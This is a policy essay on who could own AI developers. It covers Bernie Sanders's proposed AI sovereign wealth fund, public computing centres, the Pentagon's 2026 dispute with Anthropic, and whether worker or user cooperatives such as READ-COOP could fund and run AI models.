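### Public developers and public computers

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier want governments to build and run their own AI models. Private developers would then have to match the public model to win customers, much as private health insurers would have to match a public insurance plan.

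A public developer doesn't need revenue, so it can spend another three months on tests without alarming investors. But it puts pressure on private developers only if their customers might switch to it, and Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Competing would be expensive, since Anthropic alone has promised Google and Amazon at least $231 billion for computing by 2036. A legislature that spent even a tenth of that would probably want its model near the top of the rankings, so the public developer would face competitive pressure too.

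Public computing centres are cheaper and less ambitious. SB 53, the California law that protects AI whistleblowers, also provides for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for AI research. A group that includes academics and union representatives is supposed to send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027, with the University of California as the preferred host. But this provision takes effect only once the legislature funds it. The federal government has run a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, since 2024. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft contributed some of its computing.

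Such centres let university researchers run experiments that they couldn't otherwise afford, including independent checks on published models. The centres do not give the state the right to inspect or delay a private developer's next model.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This includes income from AI data centres, chips and advanced robots, and from models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, so the bill would apply to Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest.

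Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the fund 50% of every class. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each owner's fraction of the company would halve. Elon Musk, for example, had about 82% of the votes at SpaceX when it listed. If SpaceX passed xAI to its shareholders on the same terms, the tax would leave him with about 41% of xAI's votes and give the fund 50%. The fund could then block any shareholder decision and would need only a little support from other shareholders to win a vote.

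At Anthropic, the fund would apparently receive copies of the founders' and the trust's special shares. The fund could then block directors either group wanted to elect, but it couldn't fill those seats alone.

The bill's separation rules would also affect OpenAI, because they bar a covered company from sharing a director with any organisation that isn't also covered. Nine people sit on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation. Read literally, the bill would make them choose between the two boards, which would end the overlap that is the weakest point in the foundation's control.

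An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate its seven members from lists provided by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, none could own shares in a covered company, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

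The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so. They could therefore vote to delay a risky model, or to make a developer's suppliers pay data workers in Nairobi a living wage, though the bill would not require them to do either.

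The bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This probably prevents the fund from using its half of every American developer to slow a race between them through a joint pause. The commission could still press each developer separately for stricter tests.

The bill could also make it harder to raise money, because a company that issued new shares would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, half of which belongs to the fund, and it raises $100 billion from new investors. If the company is then worth $1.1 trillion, the fund's half grows from $500 billion to $550 billion. The new investors own $100 billion, so the founders and earlier investors are left with $450 billion, down from $500 billion. They would gain only if each dollar raised added more than two dollars to the company's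 value. The same rule covers shares for employees. Developers could borrow instead, but they may not earn steady enough profits to make the regular payments lenders want.

The bill may be unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that it would violate the Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the idea behind the bill, defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* as a tax paid in shares. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but courts might treat a tax that takes half of a company differently.

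They may never have to decide, because the bill is unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### What the fund could pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value annually, which would initially be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people. Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

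Finding the cash would be harder. Sanders told reporters it would come from dividends, according to Roll Call, but acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable yet. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. Anthropic's part of the $700 billion, based on its listing value of about $1.5 trillion, would be $75 billion a year, but its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was only $3.9 billion.

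The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026) that the fund could sell shares, but its stake would then shrink. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, a 50% stake would fall to about 25% in 14 years. He writes that the government could instead force companies to pay dividends, or take more shares every year, which could dilute the private owners to almost nothing. It isn't clear whether the fund would be allowed to sell shares. Roll Call reports that it would not, while Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales. The bill provides only that payments must not require a sale.

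Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would lose no money of its own, since it would get the shares for free, but households would receive smaller payments. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

A fund like this gives the public part of the extra profit developers make when employers replace staff with AI. But it pays everyone the same amount, although the losses fall on the workers who are replaced. Suppose AI replaces 100,000 workers who each earned $70,000, and developers pay $4 billion more in dividends as a result. The fund would collect $2 billion and pay everyone about $6, including the workers who lost their jobs.

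The payments would compensate authors just as loosely. The bill justifies the tax partly on the grounds that developers took people's creative work without permission. But a novelist whose books were used to train a model would receive no more than someone who had never published anything, and developers would have no new duty to ask permission.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that regular payments would give young and laid-off workers some security and therefore more bargaining power. That could become true if the fund grew a lot, but $1,000 is roughly a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a significant fraction of workers will probably need long-term income support. Roll Call quotes him suggesting that taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could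 pay for it. Congress could provide such support without owning shares, and could aim it at people who had lost their jobs.

Sanders and Schneier also prefer taxation to public ownership. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the energy that data centres use, which would raise money whether or not developers made a profit.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns half of an industry gains when profits rise, but it also writes the safety rules that can reduce those profits. It already has a milder form of this conflict because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. Avi-Yonah recalls that the economist Dean Baker compared this tax to a partnership in which the state holds 21%.

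If companies paid out all their after-tax profit, a 50% government stake would raise the government's share of each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to 60.5 cents: 21 cents in tax plus half of the remaining 79. A safety rule that cut developers' profits by $20 billion a year would then cost the government $12.1 billion a year instead of $4.2 billion. With a 5% stake, it would cost about $5 billion, only slightly more than now.

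Sanders and Schneier expect a government with a large stake to relax regulation, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers and users. They point to Norway's wealth fund, whose holdings in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener. Norway is a doubtful model for Sanders's plan. As the Cato Institute (2026) notes, Norway and Alaska built their funds from natural resources the state already owned or controlled. Norway's fund also invests only abroad, so it seldom owns companies its own government regulates.

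Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that an independent commission would shield the fund from political pressure, and the bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter. These safeguards would help with decisions inside the companies, but Congress would still have a conflict of interest because it would both write the AI laws and spend the fund's money.

Other supporters care more about public influence than about the money. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will get any meaningful say as a few companies remake work and public debate. They argue that public stakes in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault have limited the movement of jobs abroad. That is some reason to expect a public owner to protect workers in its own country, but most data workers live in other countries and cannot vote in the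 owner's.

Intel is a recent American example of partial public ownership. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted government grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Still, Patterson and Mallaby report in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that the commerce secretary called the heads of other technology companies, including Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Intel's shares have since risen almost 400%, and the company has cut about 15% of its workforce.

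The share price may have risen more because of demand for AI chips than because of the phone calls. Still, the government promoted the company it partly owned, as Sanders and Schneier would predict. Intel is weaker evidence about safety, because a chip factory poses few of the dangers that a government would have to regulate in an AI model.

OpenAI has suggested giving the US government 5% of the company as a way to share the gains from AI, and wants other developers to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would then have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware reports that the proposal came days after Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe voluntary deals of this kind as corruption in which companies offer shares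 in return for weaker regulation. Mallaby thinks OpenAI mainly wants the government to help it find customers.

The delay to GPT-5.6 also weakens the case for ownership, because the government held no shares in OpenAI at the time. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that federal officials likewise forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. They object that such orders are unpredictable and opaque. That is a good argument for a law on releases, but not necessarily for buying or taking shares.

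Other critics worry about innovation. Marc Hyden, in the R Street Institute's *Sanders’ Soviet approach to AI a failure in-the-making* (2026), says bureaucracies would stifle AI companies, and notes that the Soviet Union fell far behind the United States in computing. The comparison is strained, since Sanders would leave several companies competing under their own managers. The cost of raising new capital is a more convincing reason to expect slower progress. People who think AI is advancing too fast to be safe may welcome slower progress.

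### Nationalisation and a joint laboratory

Full nationalisation would remove private shareholders. A government could stop a model, move engineers from products to safety research, or merge several developers so that they no longer competed with each other, though merging the American developers would not stop them competing with China's. It would also have to pay for all their computers. Hart and colleagues' case for keeping armed forces publicly run becomes more relevant as AI becomes more like a weapon.

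Several governments could instead own one laboratory together, like CERN. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop the most advanced AI while member countries banned such work everywhere else. The ban matters more than the shared ownership, because without it a joint laboratory would be another competitor. CERN is an awkward model because its founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to make its results available, whereas an AI laboratory might have to keep dangerous models secret from countries that want them for their armies.

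China's government has influence over AI developers in which it holds only a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Funds belonging to Chinese cities have invested in Z.ai. Even developers without state investors must register their public chatbots with the internet regulator, whose rules cover political content as well as safety. The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a D− and privately owned DeepSeek an F, so state investment has not come with a strong public record on safety.

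### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished a private developer for setting limits that the government considered too strict. This conflicts with the usual assumption among supporters of public ownership that a state would be more careful than a private owner.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department wanted to add Claude to its internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the department asked for new wording that would permit "all lawful uses".

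Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday afternoon in February to agree, but it did not. He then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers from contracts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

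The government argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might interfere with its own product. Anthropic trains and updates Claude, and nobody can fully inspect how a large model works. At a court hearing in May, judges asked whether this "black box" quality justified the supply-risk designation, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The government's side also has a democratic argument, that elected officials rather than a company's managers should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that disliked the model could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

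Courts have disagreed, partly because they were ruling on designations under different laws. Fortune (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond and had not acted as if it genuinely feared sabotage. Her ruling covers eight other agencies that had dropped Anthropic's products, but MeriTalk notes that it doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from the company.

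In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the government's designation, reasoning that a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

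The state wanted fewer limits on surveillance and weapons than the private developer did. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have deleted the disputed terms without going to court, and the company would probably have had no free-speech right to assert against it. Anthropic's managers gave up government business to keep the terms, which is hard to explain as simple profit-seeking.

The Pentagon was acting as a military customer, though, and a civilian owner might have chosen differently. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses also doesn't prove that it planned mass surveillance. Sanders's commission could have voted to keep Anthropic's limits, since public safety is one of its goals. But the president would nominate its members, and the bill reserves a single seat for someone who represents "public safety or national security interests", two aims that conflicted in this dispute.

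The same administration delayed GPT-5.6 and had Fable taken offline, so it was sometimes stricter than developers about what the public could use, while resisting limits on its own use. A state that owned a developer might well be cautious about other people's use of AI but not about its own.

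## Whether workers or users could own an AI developer

Cooperative ownership would let an AI developer's workers or users run it, whichever party is in government, whereas public ownership would put politicians and their appointees in charge.

The members of a worker cooperative are its staff, and those of a user cooperative are its customers. A multistakeholder cooperative admits several groups and may reserve board seats for each. Members elect the board and decide whether to keep a surplus in the business or share it out, usually in proportion to how much each has worked or bought. Staff with shares in an ordinary company have less power. Ivanovski (2025) points out in *Varieties of Tech Worker Cooperatives* that outside investors may own part of such a company and that votes can depend on the number of shares.

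### A cooperative that makes its own AI

READ-COOP, a user cooperative in Innsbruck, runs Transkribus, an AI service that turns scans of old handwriting into searchable text. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI for other people to use (*The artificial intelligence cooperative*, 2025).

A person who buys a €250 share in READ-COOP gets one vote. Universities, archives and other institutions need four shares for each vote and can have at most five votes. The cooperative reinvests all its profit. By October 2024 it had 227 members and 36 staff, many of them part-time, and had processed 90 million page images.

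READ-COOP tests designs for new features with its members and consults them about prices. It trains its models on users' transcriptions with their consent. But it keeps its core software private to protect its income, so user ownership hasn't made it fully open.

Most people who depend on Transkribus have no vote, because the service has about 1,000 user accounts for every member of the cooperative. Only seven employees have joined as members. Attendance at the annual meeting fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025 as membership grew, though 29% is still high for a cooperative. Most of these researchers are on READ-COOP's board, and they accept that its success may be an outlier.

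### How members might run a developer

If the labellers at Sama, OpenAI's supplier in Nairobi, had owned the company, they could have voted to pay themselves more of what OpenAI paid Sama. They would still have had to pay for offices, supervisors and counselling, and they couldn't have made OpenAI pay more. In older cooperatives, worker ownership has improved job security more than wages.

Members could also set lower daily quotas and decide how closely managers monitor them. But they would lose income if their colleagues were slow or careless, so they might vote for strict monitoring. The Marxist writer Rosa Luxemburg made a similar objection more than a century ago. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici summarise her argument that workers who own a business have to govern themselves as strictly as a capitalist boss would.

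A cooperative would have one less reason to hurry a release. Cooperative shares usually keep their face value, so its staff, unlike Anthropic's, wouldn't profit from a share price that rises with each new model. But their wages would still depend on revenue, and users might want new features quickly. If a rival released a better model, members could feel the same pressure to release quickly as any other owner.

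Members would also have little financial reason to protect outsiders. A hospital that lost its records in an AI-assisted attack would have no vote in the cooperative that built the model, nor would a novelist whose books it copied. A cooperative of well-paid engineers could buy data work in Nairobi on the same terms as OpenAI did. Even in plywood mills, where the worker-owners faced the dangers themselves, ownership had no clear effect on accidents. A cooperative could reserve board seats for safety experts, but those experts would need enough votes to block a release that most members wanted.

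### Paying for a frontier model

The largest obstacle to worker or user ownership is money. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had bought all the extra shares its listing allowed them. The listing and the private sale together raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic had already raised $65 billion in May. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

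If each member bought one $250 share, a cooperative would need 478 million members to match Anthropic's listing. A million data workers on Sama's 2025 minimum salary would raise less than $3 billion even if each gave a whole year's pay. Land O'Lakes, a farm and food business that is one of America's largest cooperatives, had sales of $16.2 billion in 2024. Matching the listing would take more than seven years of those sales, and its profits are much smaller than its sales.

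Real cooperatives have raised far less. Figures from Terras and colleagues imply that READ-COOP's members have paid about €255,000 in total for their shares, assuming each private member holds one. The European Union had spent €10.6 million on the research behind Transkribus before the cooperative existed.

Tortorici (2026), in *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?*, surveyed platform cooperatives, which run online services that connect different groups of users. Of the 27 active cooperatives that replied, 14 had raised $100,000 or less since they were founded, and they ranked access to finance as their biggest problem.

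Outside investors could in principle provide the missing money without getting votes, as Amazon and Google did at Anthropic. But Anthropic's founders also own shares, so they gain when its investors do, whereas members of a cooperative could vote to spend the gains on higher wages or lower prices. Investors would probably ask for a fixed return or for limits on such votes, and any limits would reduce the members' control.

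### Building on someone else's model

Cooperatives can avoid most of this cost by using models that other organisations have trained. Land O'Lakes worked with Microsoft on an assistant, Oz. According to Fortune's *Why Land O’Lakes is piloting a new AI tool called Oz* (2025), Oz helps crop advisers plan for differences in weather and soil. CoBank's *How AI is empowering agriculture retailers* describes how Key Cooperative in Iowa uses AI to write reports, prepare crop advice and summarise customers' opinions.

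Farmers who own their supplier have some protection against an AI adviser that recommends too much fertiliser, because part of any extra profit comes back to them. But they have no say in how Microsoft trains its models or what it charges.

Programmers have formed cooperatives too. Animorph, a British worker cooperative, makes augmented-reality tools for people with dementia. In Argentina, a federation called Facttic helps technology cooperatives share skills and win contracts together. Such businesses mainly need skilled people, so they can start with little capital.

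### Drivers, engineers and an app

The Drivers Cooperative in New York took on the harder task of competing with Uber and Lyft, which grew on venture capital. Tortorici studied the cooperative through 16 interviews and months of observation for *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (2026).

The cooperative raised $300,000 from foundations before launching publicly in 2021, and later raised another $1.6 million through crowdfunding. In 2022 its drivers made 165,000 trips and it took in $6.1 million. It set drivers' pay about 10% above the city's minimum and its fares about 5% lower, according to John (2024), in *Innovator Update*. This helped drivers and passengers but left little money for software.

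The cooperative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022 alone, but drivers still lost trips because of faults in it. By late 2023, engineering cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying its drivers. The drivers earned $20 to $40 an hour and wanted to spend less on the app, but the engineers expected the New York market rate of $150 to $200 an hour.

One of the cooperative's founders, Erik Forman, left the board in October 2023 and kept developing its app with the engineers through a new company. The drivers went back to using another firm's software. By summer 2024 revenue had fallen by about 60%, and fewer than 50 people drove full-time, mostly on subcontracts to carry disabled passengers for the public transport authority. By September 2025 the cooperative had recovered enough to use the app again, and drivers in Colorado had also adopted it.

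Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, blames mismanagement, broken promises and power struggles for the cooperative's troubles. Tortorici puts more weight on the app's cost and the lack of capital, but accepts that one case can't settle which mattered most. Both explanations are probably partly right. A single bad app nearly ruined the cooperative, which didn't have Uber's money to fix expensive mistakes.

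An AI developer that admitted both engineers and data workers as owners would have an even wider pay gap. If everyone had one vote, the data workers could outnumber the engineers and cap their pay, and the engineers could leave for a company that offers shares. If the engineers had more votes, the data workers would be owners with little control. Hansmann's theory predicts this kind of conflict, since it holds that firms are costly to govern when their owners want different things.

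### When a cooperative succeeds

If a cooperative succeeds, its members also gain a reason to sell it. Suppose an AI cooperative with 1,000 members becomes worth $2 billion. A member who leaves gets back the price of one share, but if the members sell the business to investors, each receives $2 million. Even people who joined because they believed in cooperatives might vote to sell. A charter could remove this incentive by giving the proceeds of any sale to other cooperatives, but that would also put off investors who hope for a sale.

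More often, cooperatives change gradually. Scholz and Tortorici cite Raiffeisen Bank International in Austria and the Co-operative Bank of Kenya, which grew out of cooperative movements and now trade on stock exchanges. They also write that most of the workforce at Mondragon, the Basque group people often cite as proof that worker ownership can work on a large scale, is outside its cooperative structure. Managers also tend to gain power at members' expense as a cooperative grows, and READ-COOP's falling attendance may be an early sign of this.

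### A royalty in place of part of the wage

*Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* proposes that data workers instead earn an ownership stake in each model they train and a long-term royalty from it, so that they keep some income if the model replaces their work. In a survey, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said they would give up 25% of their earnings for such a stake.

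Suppose 50 people each label data for 100 hours and can earn either $8 an hour or $6 an hour plus an equal share of 5% of the model's revenue.

| Model's total revenue | Royalty per worker | Total pay per worker | Compared with the $800 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it fails | $0 | $600 | $200 less |
| $200,000 | $200 | $800 | The same |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $1,600 | $800 more |

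If the model fails, the developer loses $30,000 in pay instead of $40,000, and the workers lose the other $10,000. Suppose half of all models fail, three in ten earn $200,000 and two in ten earn $1 million. A worker would gain $60 on average but have an even chance of losing $200. An investor can spread that risk over a hundred models, while a labeller may work on only two or three a year.

The poorest workers could least afford to risk part of their wages on a stake in the developer. If the lowest-paid labellers on OpenAI's Nairobi contract had given up a quarter of their $1.32 an hour, they would have taken home 99 cents an hour. It would be safer to pay the full wage plus a royalty, much as the Indian nonprofit Karya passes on the proceeds to workers when it resells their data.

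The proposal also acknowledges that someone has to find buyers for the models, pay for training them and work out what each person's labels are worth. Valuing labels is difficult because a few labels on cases of a rare disease may improve a medical model more than thousands of routine ones. Workers would also need some control over the model, because otherwise the developer could replace it with a new version after a year and stop paying the royalty.

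### Scholz's case for linking cooperatives

Trebor Scholz, who coined the term "platform cooperativism" in 2014, argues that cooperatives should work together. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he and Mark Esposito propose a "solidarity stack" in which cooperatives and public bodies own every layer of AI production, from minerals and data centres to data, labour and applications. They argue that a cooperative that rents its computers and models from large companies remains dependent on those companies.

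Some of what a worker- or user-owned AI developer would need already exists. Hostsharing, a German cooperative, runs servers for its members. In Kenya, the Gamayyar African Tech Workers Cooperative brings together moderators, labellers and engineers to explore whether they can develop local AI models. OpenCourier is a set of technical rules that lets worker-owned delivery services find one another and exchange orders. Scholz and Esposito describe several of these efforts as small or experimental.

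The best precedent for user-owned AI developers is rural electricity in the United States. From the 1930s, farmers formed cooperatives with federal support to build power lines, and these cooperatives still supply about 42 million people. But households can't easily switch to another electricity network, while chatbot users can quickly switch to a better chatbot, so an AI cooperative would have to keep improving its models to keep its customers.

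Small cooperatives could not raise enough money by joining together either. Terras and colleagues count 638 entries in a worldwide directory of platform cooperatives. If each gave $100,000, the total would be $64 million, about 0.05% of what Anthropic's listing raised. A contribution of $120 from each of the cooperative movement's roughly one billion members would be enough, but most of them joined a credit union or a farm supplier, not an AI project. Scholz and Esposito concede that the movement's international alliance exists mainly to represent cooperatives, not to run shared technology.

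Scholz and Tortorici acknowledge that computing and expertise are expensive, and think the most plausible route is shared ownership with public institutions. That would bring in public money, but also a government partner with its own aims.

### What cooperatives can do now

| Part of AI production | Can cooperatives do it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data work | Yes | Winning orders from a few powerful buyers |
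| Applications | Yes | Dependence on whoever supplies the model |
| Small, specialised models | Yes, usually with grants | Paying for research before there is any income |
| Hosting | On a small scale | Matching the prices of large cloud companies |
| Frontier models | No | Tens of billions of dollars, raised again and again |

READ-COOP's approach to small models is the easiest to copy. It adapted TrOCR, a text-recognition model that other researchers had published, and added about 180,000 pages of handwriting to the training data. Its members had both the documents and a use for the resulting model, which a general chatbot company wouldn't have had.

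Cooperatives could do the same with Apertus, since Swiss public institutions have already paid to train it. Members could decide which of their own data to add, who may use the model and what to charge. The Swiss team would still choose the original training data, and the members' decisions would not affect how OpenAI or Anthropic test their next models.
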